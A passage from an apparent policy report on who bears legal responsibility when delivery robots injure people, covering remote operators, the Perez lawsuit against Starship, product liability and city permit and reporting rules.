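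Most of these differences favour the remote operator, though not in every situation. Someone who watches a show while remotely driving a robot through a crosswalk is in much the same position as Vasquez. They have accepted responsibility for controlling one machine, and their attention is the main thing that could prevent a crash. A prosecutor could reasonably rely on her case against such an operator, but it would be a poor guide for judging one whose screen showed no alert because the robot hadn't detected a problem.

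### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can get the blame for failures of automated systems they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone absorbs blame to protect the technology, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish developed the idea by studying several well-known accidents and how the media covered them.

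Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, which reproduces an Observer newspaper column, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in Tempe. Each was the last person who could in theory have prevented the disaster, but other people had designed the system, and it had put them in a difficult position before they made any mistake.

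Remote operators are easy to blame after a crash. The company's log names the operator, and a failure to press stop is much easier to explain than a fault in how three sensors detect glass. The log is less likely to name the manager who raised the number of robots per person from 10 to 20, and it won't show who approved a daily route over a railway line. State laws add to this imbalance by excluding the dispatcher from operator status, even when sending the robot out was the most serious mistake.

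Coco blamed its robot's crash into the Chicago bus shelter partly on "operator judgment", according to GRASP Lab. Elish's argument explains part of what happened, since the sensors had missed the glass and Coco did not yet have a rule against driving through shelters.

But the operator still chose to take the robot through the shelter. The Serve operator who drove the robot past the police tape in Hollywood had even more control, because the robot was already standing still and the operator had time to think. Calling either operator a crumple zone would ignore the decision they made.

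The main reply to Elish is that people with real authority over a machine should answer for how they use it, because otherwise nobody at the controls has a personal reason to be careful. Her argument allows for this, since she objects to blaming people who had *limited* control. The disagreement is mostly about how much control someone had in a particular accident.

Whether a remote operator is at fault depends on what they could see, how long they had to react and whether the controls worked. No remote operator can react in time when a child steps out just ahead of a robot, so blaming the operator for that collision would be unreasonable. Blame is more reasonable when a robot has been stuck on railway tracks for 15 minutes and an alert reached an operator who could have phoned the railway. If the alert never arrived, or the operator was helping another robot in a crosswalk, the fault lies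 mainly with whoever designed the system or set the staffing levels.

It may be fair to warn or fire an operator who makes a bad decision with good information. Criminal punishment should require much worse conduct, such as driving while drunk, watching a film instead of the video feed or deliberately steering at someone. An honest misjudgement based on a flat, delayed picture should not be a crime, even when the injury is serious.

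Companies can also build a moral crumple zone into their own rules. If a company tells each remote operator to watch all 20 robots at all times, nobody can follow the rule, so almost every accident will involve a breach of it. The company could then call the operator careless, or even argue that the operator was acting outside the job by breaking the rule. Before blaming the operator, a court or prosecutor should find out whether anyone on that shift could have followed the rule.

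## Who pays for an injury

When a delivery robot injures someone, the operating company or its insurer is the most likely to pay, because the company usually directs the staff, controls the software and holds the insurance. In an American court, the injured person normally has to prove that a worker or the company itself was careless, or that the robot was defective, not just that the company's robot was involved. Most of the evidence is on the company's computers.

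### The reversing robot in Tempe

On the morning of September 22, 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, was working at the entrance to a garage at Arizona State University. The police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), describes what two campus cameras recorded. A Starship robot moved about four feet along the sidewalk, stopped and backed up, apparently because a car was entering the garage. It waited and set off again. Perez let it pass and walked behind it. The robot abruptly reversed, hit her and kept reversing as she fell.

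The robot then drove forward a few feet and reversed toward her again while she was on the ground. One passage in the report could mean that it struck her a second time, but the analyst who found the footage wrote that it stopped before reaching her. The officer saw nothing in front of the robot that would explain why it had changed direction.

Perez had a four-inch cut on her arm and pain in her lower back. Doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, according to the lawsuit described in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). Her lawyers say the injury has left her with a lifelong impairment.

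Perez's complaint names Starship and an unidentified remote operator. According to FOX 10 Phoenix, it alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backward into her. Perez can allege both because she cannot know which is true until she sees Starship's records.

### The remote operator and the employer

To win against the remote operator, Perez has to show that a careful person in the operator's position would have acted differently and that this would have prevented her injury. That should be fairly easy if the operator steered the robot backward without checking behind it.

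The failure to intervene is harder to prove. Perez was right behind the robot when it reversed, so no remote operator could have reacted in time. She has a better argument that an operator who had just seen the robot's first sudden reversal could have paused it until the people nearby had gone. Starship could answer that the first reversal looked sensible because the robot was backing away from a car.

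Few remote operators could afford to compensate someone for a spinal fracture, so their negligence matters mainly because it can make their employer vicariously liable. Vicarious liability is an employer's duty to pay for harm a worker negligently causes while doing the job. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the employer did anything wrong, but does have to show that a worker was negligent. Software isn't an employee, so if the software was driving and nobody should have stepped in, the company isn't vicariously liable.

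A business generally doesn't have to pay for the negligence of an independent contractor, so a company that hires its remote operators through a call centre could tell the injured person to sue the call centre, possibly in another country. Courts look at who controls the work as well as what the contract calls the worker. A company that trains the operators, writes their rules and assigns them robots through its own software controls nearly every important part of the work, so the contractor defence should usually fail.

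### The company's own carelessness

An operating company can also be negligent even when its remote operator did nothing wrong. Suppose one person supervises 20 robots and is helping one of them when another stops in a crosswalk and a cyclist hits it. The operator couldn't help both robots at once, so the cyclist would argue that the company should have had more people on duty.

To prove that understaffing caused the injury, the cyclist has to show more than the supervision ratio. The cyclist also has to show that another operator would have moved the robot in time, which depends on how many requests were waiting at that minute. A Starship employee told police that 19 robots were out when Perez was hurt, but the police report doesn't record how many people were supervising them.

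An injured person could also claim that the company trained its operators poorly. Coco banned its operators from driving through bus shelters only after the Chicago crash. American courts generally don't accept a later safety measure as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so might discourage companies from fixing hazards. The ban would be much more useful to someone hurt in a second shelter crash, since it shows that Coco already knew about the danger.

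A court may let the jury infer negligence from the accident itself if that kind of accident rarely happens without carelessness and the defendant controlled the machine. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It may well apply when a robot backs into a pedestrian for no visible reason, although Starship could reply that even a well-maintained sensor can fail.

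Breaking a safety law can also help prove negligence. In many states, the violation itself counts as negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered. The plaintiff still has to prove that the violation caused the injury. Perez claims that Starship's robot failed to yield to a pedestrian.

An electric-bike rider in Austin makes a similar claim against Avride. He says one of its robots failed to yield at an intersection on September 10, 2024, and he is seeking up to $250,000, according to Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025). Avride denies all the allegations and blames the rider's negligence, the radio station KUSJ-FM reports.

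Avride has made that defence harder to argue. A spokesperson said that robots aren't technically pedestrians and "have to give right away to all other kinds of traffic", according to KFYO, another Texas station. Texas law also requires delivery robots to yield to all other traffic, including pedestrians. The rider's lawyer will surely want to use the spokesperson's statement to show the jury that Avride knew its robots had to yield.

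### Proving that the robot was defective

Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. In Arizona, the injured person must show that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, that the defect existed when the product left the defendant's control, and that it caused the injury. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona listed these requirements, quoting an earlier state case.

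The Arizona Supreme Court (2026) clarified the test on July 7, 2026, in a case about a driver who fell asleep in a Toyota 4Runner and hit another vehicle. The injured people argued that the 4Runner was defective because it had no lane-departure warning system. The court unanimously rejected that argument. A plaintiff must first prove a defect, then prove separately that the defect made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts should judge the product as the company designed and sold it, rather than compare it with one that has more safety features.

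This will weaken claims that a robot should have had a rear camera or an outside stop button. It matters less to Perez, who can argue that her robot's existing equipment malfunctioned. The court also relied on the driver's duty to stay awake and control the car. A robot driving itself has no driver with that duty, so its maker can't rely on the same reasoning.

Even so, Perez will probably need an engineer to explain what went wrong. In *Jauregui v. Paccar Inc* (2026), a plaintiff claimed that a driver-assistance system was defective because its design allowed one false alert every 1,000 miles and one needless braking every 5,000. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found her description of the system too vague for the court to weigh the system's risks against its benefits. A pedestrian who can say only that "the software made a mistake" will have the same problem.

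Starship may have another defence, because it didn't sell the robot to anyone at the scene. Arizona's rule, which comes from a widely used summary of American injury law, applies to "one who sells any product", according to vLex's *Ultimate User, Consumer, or Bystander*, but Starship makes its robots and runs them itself. The requirement that the defect existed when the robot left the company's control is also hard to apply, since the company still controls it.

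A court should be reluctant to accept this defence, because it would give a company that keeps its robots more protection than one that sells them. Many American courts have extended the rule to businesses that lease out products. But an injured person would be wise to claim negligence too, as Perez does. If a bought-in part such as a distance sensor caused the accident, its manufacturer is also a possible defendant, because it did sell the part.

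### Did Perez sue in time?

Arizona allows two years to sue over a personal injury, under the Arizona Legislature's *Injury to person; injury when death ensues; injury to property*, so Perez's deadline was September 22, 2025, unless an exception applies. The news reports don't give her filing date, but on July 30, 2026, ten months after the deadline, FOX 10 Phoenix called the lawsuit new.

The exceptions to Arizona's filing deadline don't fit Perez's case well. According to AllLaw's *What is the Personal Injury Statute of Limitations in Arizona?*, time the defendant spends out of state may not count toward the deadline, and the filing period can start later if the person couldn't have known about the injury. But Starship had an office in Tempe, and Perez knew at once that the robot had hurt her, even if doctors found the fracture later.

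Reporters may have noticed the lawsuit some time after it was filed. Starship had already responded by the time Carey (2026) described its defences in *Can You Believe It?*. The company blamed Perez's own negligence, injuries she already had and a third party. Carey doesn't mention a missed filing deadline, a defence Starship would normally have to raise itself. This is weak evidence that Perez filed in time, because Carey's account may not cover Starship's whole answer. The court's filing stamp would show when she filed.

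Perez's old back injury, one of Starship's defences, doesn't excuse the company from paying for new damage, but it can lead to a long argument about which damage is new. The unnamed third party Starship also blames might be the driver entering the garage, whose car may have caused the robot's first reversal. Starship's claim that Perez was at fault for walking behind a robot that had just passed her seems weak, unless the jury thinks the earlier reversal should have warned her.

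The robot's own records may be the most important evidence. KYMA and Carey both report that Starship gave police footage from the robot, but the police report doesn't support this. According to the police report, Starship expected to have the footage about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock, and there is no later note that anything arrived.

If Starship has deleted the footage or control log, Perez could ask the court to penalise the company. A business usually has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Starship's representative asked for Perez's details that same day to offer her insurance information and "promo codes", which suggests the company already expected a claim.

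Perez was also at work when she was hurt, so workers' compensation may have covered her medical care and part of her wages regardless of fault. The workers' compensation insurer can usually recover what it paid from a later award, so Perez may take home much less than the verdict.

The university is a less promising defendant because workers' compensation normally prevents employees from suing their employer for negligence. Someone who didn't work there would have faced much shorter deadlines. Claims against Arizona public bodies usually require written notice within 180 days and a lawsuit within one year, according to Nolo's *Arizona Personal Injury Laws and Statutes of Limitations*.

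### Conor Shannon's claim against Avride and Uber

Conor Shannon, the Jersey City cyclist who collided with an Avride robot in October 2025, broke his collarbone, had a concussion and missed several days of work. His collarbone still hadn't fully healed when he spoke to Newsweek more than six months later.

Shannon does not appear to have sued yet. Despite its headline, News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) reports only that he had hired a lawyer, Adam Lederman, to do so. Newsweek reported four days later that Lederman had not yet filed. On July 17, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) still described Shannon as planning to sue, and there appears to be no later report of a filing. New Jersey allows two years for such claims, so he has until October 22, 2027.

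Shannon's claim against Avride is fairly strong on the known facts. Sarah Ahern saw the robot pull directly into Shannon's path, and Avride made and operated the robot. Avride will probably argue that Shannon was riding too fast or not paying attention. The robot's cameras may show how long he had to react.

Lederman accuses Avride of "beta testing in the real world", and Perez's lawyers say that Starship used the campus as a testing ground. This could anger a jury, but it doesn't prove negligence by itself, because every robot company learns from public streets. A report of an earlier robot entering a bike lane would help Lederman more, because it would show that Avride knew about this danger.

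He also told News 12 that Shannon's might be the first reported serious injury from a delivery robot, but Perez was injured two years earlier, and the Austin rider had already claimed serious injuries.

Uber will be harder to hold responsible. Shannon would first have to show that the robot was on an Uber delivery. He would then have to prove either that Uber controlled Avride's work closely enough to be liable for it or that Uber was itself careless, for example by choosing a partner without checking its safety record.

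Lederman has reason to ask what Uber knew about the Austin collision. It happened shortly before Uber announced its partnership with Avride in October 2024, and the rider had sued by September 2025, before Shannon's crash, so Uber could have known about both the collision and the lawsuit. But one disputed collision is weak evidence that Avride was too dangerous to work with.

Restaurants face a similar test. A restaurant that only loaded the food has done nothing to cause a crash, but one that knowingly sent a robot into a flooded street may have to pay, because the clause that excludes dispatchers from the statutory definition of operator doesn't protect them from a negligence claim.

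The businesses can also agree among themselves who will cover the losses, using an indemnity, which is a promise by one business to cover another's losses. At the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, Starship's agreement is with the caterer Chartwells, not the university, and Chartwells is responsible for resolving complaints, losses and damages, according to MuckRock's *Starship delivery robot reports*. This arrangement doesn't stop an injured student from suing Starship. It may determine which business reimburses the other afterwards, but an indemnity is worth very little if the business that gave it has neither money nor insurance. A restaurant that a platform has automatically enrolled in robot delivery should check whether it has agreed to indemnify anyone.

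### One broken hip, three causes

Suppose a robot in Phoenix knocks down a 60-year-old man, who breaks his hip. His medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $300,000. One company made the robot and sold it to another, which runs the fleet and employs the remote operators.

In one version, the robot's software is driving and misclassifies the man's grey coat as a shadow. It sends no alert, so the remote operator has no reason to look. The man's main claim is against the maker for a defective product. He could also sue the operating company if it kept sending its robots out after they had made the same error.

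In another version, a remote operator drives the robot backward without checking the rear camera, and the robot has no sensor that could detect the man. The operator is negligent, and the operating company pays. If the log shows that the operator's video had frozen, the operator may not be at fault, but the company will have to explain why the robot could still move without working video.

In the last version, the robot detects the man and warns the operator, who assumes it's another false alarm and clicks "go". The robot then moves forward and hits him. The operator made the mistake, even though the robot had the information it needed to reject the command.

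The maker would probably rely on the Toyota decision and argue that refusing commands is an extra safety feature. The man has a good answer, since the 4Runner had no system to detect that it was leaving its lane, but this robot detected a person and drove into him anyway. Operators who see many false alarms will predictably dismiss a real one, so the maker should have designed the robot with that mistake in mind.

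| What caused the injury | Most likely payer | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|
| Software error | The robot's maker, and possibly the operating company | The software was driving, what its sensors recorded, which version it used |
| Wrong human command | The operating company, for its employee | Who was driving, what was on the screen, when each command arrived |
| Command the robot should have refused | The operating company and the maker | The warning, the operator's override, the software's decision to obey |

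The last two versions look the same on a bystander's video. If the log records the "go" command but not the warning, the maker may escape liability and the operator will take all the blame.

States differ in how they divide damages among defendants. In Arizona, most defendants pay only their own share, even in product liability cases. Claims Journal (2007) reports that the state's supreme court unanimously upheld this law in a dispute over a leaking water filter that one company had made with another's parts.

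Suppose a jury in the last version puts 50% of the fault on the maker, 40% on the operator and 10% on the man, who was looking at his phone. The maker owes $150,000, the operating company owes $120,000 for its employee's mistake, and the man bears the other $30,000. If the maker goes bankrupt, the man also loses most or all of the maker's $150,000, because the operating company doesn't have to cover that share. If one company had both made and operated the robot, it would owe him $270,000.

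In Texas, someone who is more than 50% at fault recovers nothing, according to the law firm Joe I. Zaid & Associates. New Jersey has a similar cut-off. It also lets an injured person collect the whole award from a defendant at least 60% at fault, which would help Shannon if a jury blamed both Avride and Uber.

### How far $100,000 goes

Arizona requires an operating company to have at least $100,000 of general liability cover, according to Counsel Stack's *Arizona § 28-1228*. Carey's figure of "up to $10,000" is wrong. Arizona's wording doesn't make clear whether the amount applies to each robot, each accident or the whole policy. Pennsylvania specifies $100,000 per incident, according to Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania § 8519*, so two people hurt in the same crash might have to share it.

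A serious injury can easily cost more than a $100,000 policy covers. Austin Lawyer's *June 2025 District & County Court Jury Trial Verdicts* (2025) lists a Texas car crash in which the jury awarded $263,513 for medical care alone. Damages for pain and physical impairment brought the total to about $458,500. The injured person was 5% at fault, which would reduce the award to about $435,600. A $100,000 policy would cover 23% of that.

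This is one car crash, not an average. Another jury that month awarded a plaintiff $1,000 for past physical pain and $2,000 for past mental anguish. Arizona requires car drivers to carry only $25,000 in liability insurance for one person's injuries. Delivery robots are also much lighter and slower than cars, but a broken hip or spine costs about the same to treat whatever caused the fall.

The insurance minimum doesn't limit what a company owes. The company must pay any damages above its coverage itself, though it can buy more than the minimum. An injured person may not be paid in full if the company has neither extra coverage nor enough money. Serve's direct costs were almost four times its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and a smaller company with similar finances might not survive a large verdict. A minimum of $1 million per incident would be more sensible for fleets that run all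 day among pedestrians.

### The new European product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Robots already on the street by that date generally stay under the old rules from 1985. Member states have to write the new rules into national law, so the details of a court case will still differ between countries.

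The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. A manufacturer also remains responsible for updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update that safety requires. A robot that was safe when it left the factory can therefore become defective later because of an update or the lack of one. The directive also covers robots that a company like Starship keeps instead of selling, because it applies once a robot is first put into commercial use.

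An injured person who presents a plausible claim can also ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant records, and the court can require the company to present them in an understandable form. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs can already demand documents from the other side, so this right to seek disclosure is a bigger change for much of Europe than it would be for Perez.

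If a company fails to disclose the records, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury. A robot backing into a pedestrian for no visible reason might well count as such a malfunction. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

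The directive would help the man with the broken hip most in the first version, where the software mistook his coat for a shadow, because he wouldn't have to find the faulty line of code. It would also help him in the last version, because a robot that obeys a command to drive into someone it has detected isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. It would do little for him in the version where a human reversed without looking, and he would need to rely on national rules about negligence and employers.

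The European Commission had planned to make those claims easier too. Its September 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Europe therefore has common liability rules for injuries caused by defective robots, but not for those caused by careless remote operators.

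### Whether companies should pay without fault

Legal scholars disagree about whether the company behind a robot should pay only when someone was at fault or whenever the robot causes an injury. Making the company pay for every injury would be a broader form of strict liability than product liability, because the injured person wouldn't even have to prove that the robot was defective.

The economic argument for strict liability goes back to Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a business that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to count that harm when deciding how much of a risky activity to do. Suppose a delivery company takes reasonable care, but its robots still cause one $400,000 injury every two million deliveries, or 20 cents of harm per delivery. If it earns 10 cents per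 delivery, it keeps that profit under negligence while pedestrians bear the harm. Under strict liability, it would lose 10 cents per delivery, so it would have to make its robots safer, charge more or run fewer of them.

David Vladeck adds a practical reason in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which is mainly about driverless cars. Nobody will be able to explain some accidents, and investigating them may cost more than the injury. He proposes making companies pay in those cases so that they spread the cost through prices and insurance. This applies well to Perez, who knows that the robot reversed into her. Her lawyers shouldn't need to reconstruct its software to establish who pays for her back injury.

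Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that once a company can show its machine is safer than a reasonable person doing the same job, courts should judge the machine's mistakes under negligence, as they would a person's, instead of strict liability. Applying strict liability only to machines would make automation more expensive even where it saves lives. If a delivery robot replaces a courier in a two-ton car, for example, the public may be better off even though the robot sometimes knocks somebody over.

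Supporters of strict liability can reply that if robots cause less harm than couriers' cars, companies will owe less compensation and can afford to pay it. Abbott's concern is still valid while couriers pay only for proven carelessness, because robot companies would then have to pay for some injuries that couriers wouldn't. Applying strict liability to both would solve this, though legislators are unlikely to change the rules for every delivery driver because of a few thousand robots. Abbott's test also requires a reliable comparison of robots with human couriers, and companies like Serve haven't published the accident and mileage figures needed to make one.

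Another objection is that strict liability could make pedestrians careless or reward people who jump in front of robots. Reducing the award when the injured person is partly at fault would address most of this concern, and few people would risk serious injury for a claim. A harder problem is deciding what the robot "caused". If a cyclist looking at a phone rides into a robot that has been parked against a wall for ten minutes, making the company pay seems unfair.

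A reasonable rule would make the operating company pay when its moving robot hits someone, reduce the payment if that person was careless, and let the company recover money from the maker if the robot was defective. Negligence would remain the rule for stationary robots, because the company's fault depends on whether the robot was parked out of the way, such as neatly against a wall, or left as an obstruction, such as across a curb ramp.

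## What cities can know, forbid and enforce

In spring 2026 an Avride robot delivering for Uber Eats bumped into Li Gordon-Washington, 25, from behind at a street corner in central Philadelphia. She kicked it, and it came at her once or twice more before the light changed and she could walk away. She had only a scratch, but the robot weighs about 150 pounds (68 kg), and she worried that a child or an elderly person might be hurt more seriously. Reporting it took her about ten phone calls and half a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*.

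### Who takes the complaint

Uber's support agent didn't seem to know that the company had robots in Philadelphia. Avride offered to file a report with its insurer, although Gordon-Washington said she wasn't making a claim. The state's Bureau of Consumer Protection told her the case was "a first" and sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber and Lyft in the city but not the robots. She also told the mayor's office and her council member. At 311, the city's non-emergency line, a dispatcher suggested she file a police report to get the video.

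The right agency was PennDOT, the state transport department, which authorises delivery robot companies and takes complaints about them by email. Avride had already reported the collision to PennDOT, which told the newspaper that it was the first such incident officially reported in Pennsylvania.

Avride said the robot made "minor contact" while finishing a turn it had already begun. That doesn't explain why the robot kept moving toward the woman it hit, or show whether a remote operator was involved. The company reported the collision through the state's reporting system, but the woman had no obvious way to add her account.

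Federal agencies did not help either. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested contacting the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA said that a slow robot travelling mostly on sidewalks isn't a motor vehicle under the law it enforces, and referred complaints back to state and local authorities.

NHTSA's answer fits today's typical robot better than some newer ones. Coco's latest model can use streets and bike lanes at up to 13 mph, and DoorDash's Dot also travels on roads. But NHTSA has traditionally excluded unusual-looking vehicles that can't exceed 20 mph, so these robots may also fall outside its authority.

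Without a federal record, nobody is responsible for noticing that the same fault has appeared in Philadelphia, Jersey City and Austin. Aidan Carickhoff, a personal injury lawyer, told the Inquirer that the federal government could collect this information from the states, which wouldn't require it to regulate sidewalks.

### What companies have to report

Pennsylvania's Department of Transportation (PennDOT) can require a company to notify both the department and the local police within 24 hours of an accident that caused injury, death or property damage, according to Justia's *Powers of department* (2025). The rule sets no minimum amount of property damage.

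But the rule covers only accidents with those consequences. A company doesn't have to report that its robot trapped a wheelchair user on a curb ramp without touching her, or that it crossed on red and narrowly missed a cyclist. It also doesn't have to report that a remote operator stopped a robot just before it hit someone.

The public gets even less information than PennDOT does. The statute requires the department to publish a list of authorised companies, its orders and its policies, but doesn't mention accident reports. Avride told the Inquirer that it has no public figures on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates.

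Even a robot's weight can be hard to establish. NJDOT BPRC gives a maximum of 55 pounds for the Avride robots in Jersey City, about a third of the figure Avride gave in Philadelphia. The cities may have different models, or one of the figures may be wrong. A heavier robot hits harder, so a city should at least know how much the robots on its sidewalks weigh.

Some places seem to have no reporting duty for delivery robots. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* (2026) summarises Virginia's rules on insurance, criminal use and hazardous cargo, but lists no duty to report a crash. Arizona's robot rules don't appear to include one either. In New Jersey, NJDOT BPRC describes inconsistent incident reporting as one of the main gaps in how authorities oversee the robots.

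For automated cars, by contrast, a federal order has required companies since 2021 to report crashes to NHTSA, which publishes much of the information. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report serious crashes, including any in which an automated car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

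The federal data includes the December 2024 collision between a Waymo car and a Serve robot only because the federal reporting order required Waymo to report it. If the robot had hit a pedestrian instead, the order wouldn't have required anyone to report it.

The order doesn't cover near misses or routine interventions, which can reveal a problem much sooner than injuries do. Suppose a city records four robot injuries one year and eight the next, with the same number of deliveries. Even if the risk hadn't changed, there would be about a one in five chance of at least eight of the 12 injuries happening in the second year, so the city couldn't conclude much. If it recorded 40 near misses and then 80, the chance of an increase at least that large would be less than one in a thousand.

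Near misses are harder to define than injuries, so a city could start with events that leave a clear record, such as emergency stops, entering a road against the signal and stopping in a crosswalk for more than ten seconds.

### What state law leaves to the city

Pennsylvania gives PennDOT "general and sole regulatory authority" over delivery robots, with two exceptions for municipalities. According to Jefferson, in *New Law Legalizes Robotic Deliveries in Pennsylvania*, a municipality can open its roads to robots where the speed limit is above 25 mph but no more than 35. It can also ban robots from a road or pedestrian area after consulting the company, if it decides they would be a hazard there.

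Philadelphia could therefore close the corner where the robot hit Gordon-Washington, but it couldn't make Avride get a city permit or report its near misses. The law doesn't limit how many places a municipality can close, but declaring every sidewalk hazardous would be hard to defend for wide, quiet streets. A list of particular places, each with a reason such as a hospital entrance or a narrow sidewalk, would have a better chance in court. Jefferson, a municipal lawyer, noted before the law took effect in 2021 that no court had yet examined its limits.

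The Arizona Revised Statutes allow local rules that are "consistent" with the state's robot law. A ban on parking robots across curb ramps should pass this test, because state law already forbids unreasonable interference with pedestrians. A citywide ban on robots probably wouldn't. It is less clear whether a city could require permits or set a lower speed limit, since a company could argue that either rule restricts something the state has allowed.

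Arlington, Virginia, said it had "no regulatory control" over the robots as of April 2026, when Avride was expected to start mapping its sidewalks with one or two machines. The county can't prohibit the robots, but it can pass safety ordinances, which it suggests could keep them away from hospitals and firehouses. That power is useful, given what happened at the Jersey City fire.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents licensing and vehicle agencies, advises states in its *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* (2021) to consider letting local governments choose whether to allow robots, which companies can run them and how many. Officials from Pennsylvania's and Arizona's transport departments helped write the paper, although both states had already passed laws that give cities much less power.

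According to the paper, companies will find it inconvenient to comply with many local ordinances. This is a reasonable concern, because a robot can cross from Los Angeles into West Hollywood during a single delivery. The state could set common standards for brakes, lights and crash reports, while cities decide where robots can go and how many to allow.

| Place | What the local government can do | Who receives injury reports |
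|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Close hazardous places to robots and open some faster roads | PennDOT and local police |
| Arizona | Pass rules consistent with state law | No specific duty known |
| Virginia | Pass safety ordinances, but not a ban | No specific duty known |
| Chicago | Require permits, set zones, end the pilot | The city |
| Los Angeles | Require yearly permits and change their terms | The city sets the data rules |

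### Permits, agreements and bans

While Los Angeles was preparing its rules, Shmerling reported that a gap in California law made the robots legal in any city without its own programme. A city that does nothing can therefore end up with robots on its sidewalks.

Serve says it works with cities before launching, but it acknowledged that leaders in Glendale, next to Los Angeles, were caught off guard, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*. By July 2026, Serve had made 20,000 deliveries there in about 18 months. Its spokesperson told the council that this meant 20,000 fewer car trips, according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. But Serve estimates that cars handle only about 90% of such deliveries, which would mean about 18,000 fewer car trips.

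In the spring, Glendale's city council voted only to discuss a moratorium on delivery robots later, according to a correction in the Crescenta Valley Weekly. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* had reported that the council passed one. In July the council voted 3–2 to develop a citywide pilot instead. City staff had recommended a one-year trial with 25 robots per company in a limited area, but the council still had to settle the details.

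Culver City approved a one-year delivery robot pilot on August 10, 2026. Companies will have to follow operating regulations and sign a user agreement (City of Culver City, *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026*, 2026). The agreement will strongly emphasize what data companies can collect and whom they can share it with (Martin-Straw, *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*, 2026). A signed agreement also makes it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know the rules.

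Los Angeles has had a permit programme for several years. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* require companies to renew their permits every year and allow the city to change the terms. The rules define "Operator" as the company, which avoids the confusion in several state laws.

Enforcement is less settled. According to a September 2025 motion, Los Angeles hadn't reassessed the programme's outcomes or fees since adopting it (Los Angeles City Council (2025)). The following month, a committee recommended that the transport department analyse who should be responsible for enforcement (Los Angeles City Council, *Transportation Committee Report* (2025)).

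The department was also to consider charging for each trip instead of a flat permit fee. The city would then need to know how many trips each company makes, which would also let it calculate injuries per 100,000 deliveries.

Washington, D.C.'s transport department paused new permits while it prepared regulations, according to Citizen Portal's *Council hearing considers raising sidewalk delivery robot weight limit to 275 pounds* (2025), a machine-written summary of an October 2025 hearing. The existing limit was 90 pounds, and Avride's Philadelphia robot is far heavier than that.

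CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that Toronto banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021. A ban is the easiest rule to enforce, since any delivery robot on a sidewalk breaks it. But the city loses whatever it might gain from fewer car deliveries.

### Chicago's pilot

Chicago's council approved a delivery robot pilot in September 2022. Companies need a permit and can run robots only in the zones set by the permit rules, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022). The city uses its Emerging Business Permit, which is meant for businesses that fit no existing licence. The permit normally lasts two years and can't be renewed. The city's business licensing and transport departments manage the terms.

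Coco began deliveries in December 2024, and its permit was due to expire at the end of May 2025. McDevitt (2025) reports in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* that the council then considered extending the permit by two years to allow more time for testing. The proposal would also let the robots carry advertising. The pilot now ends after May 2027 unless the council acts.

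Serve joined in September 2025 with 50 robots and was sending out about 75 a day by March 2026, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). GRASP Lab reports that the two companies had about 100 robots in the city that spring.

The city probably knows more about these robots than Philadelphia does about Avride's. Permits require the companies to report injuries, and the transport department told WBEZ that officials review monthly reports from both companies. According to Supply Chain Dive, the head of the licensing department planned in 2022 to check 311 complaints and probably to assess the pilot halfway through. But the city didn't create a 311 category for the robots until December 2025, a year after Coco's launch, so earlier complaints may be scattered among other categories.

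Josh Robertson, the parent who petitioned for a pause, wants the city to publish its safety and accessibility findings, hold a public hearing and set clear rules. By December 8, 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The Inquirer later reported more than 4,300 signatures and 1,000 incident entries.

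People submitted these entries to a campaign against the robots. Several may describe the same blocked sidewalk, and nobody has checked them against the companies' logs, so they aren't a count of collisions. They are still useful for finding out what kinds of problems people have. The most common complaint was robots stopping in the middle of sidewalks and crosswalks, but some people also reported being hit.

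Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and struck his eyelid on its flag. He needed stitches. An injury report should reveal this hazard, which a design review could easily miss because the flag is there to make the robot easier to see.

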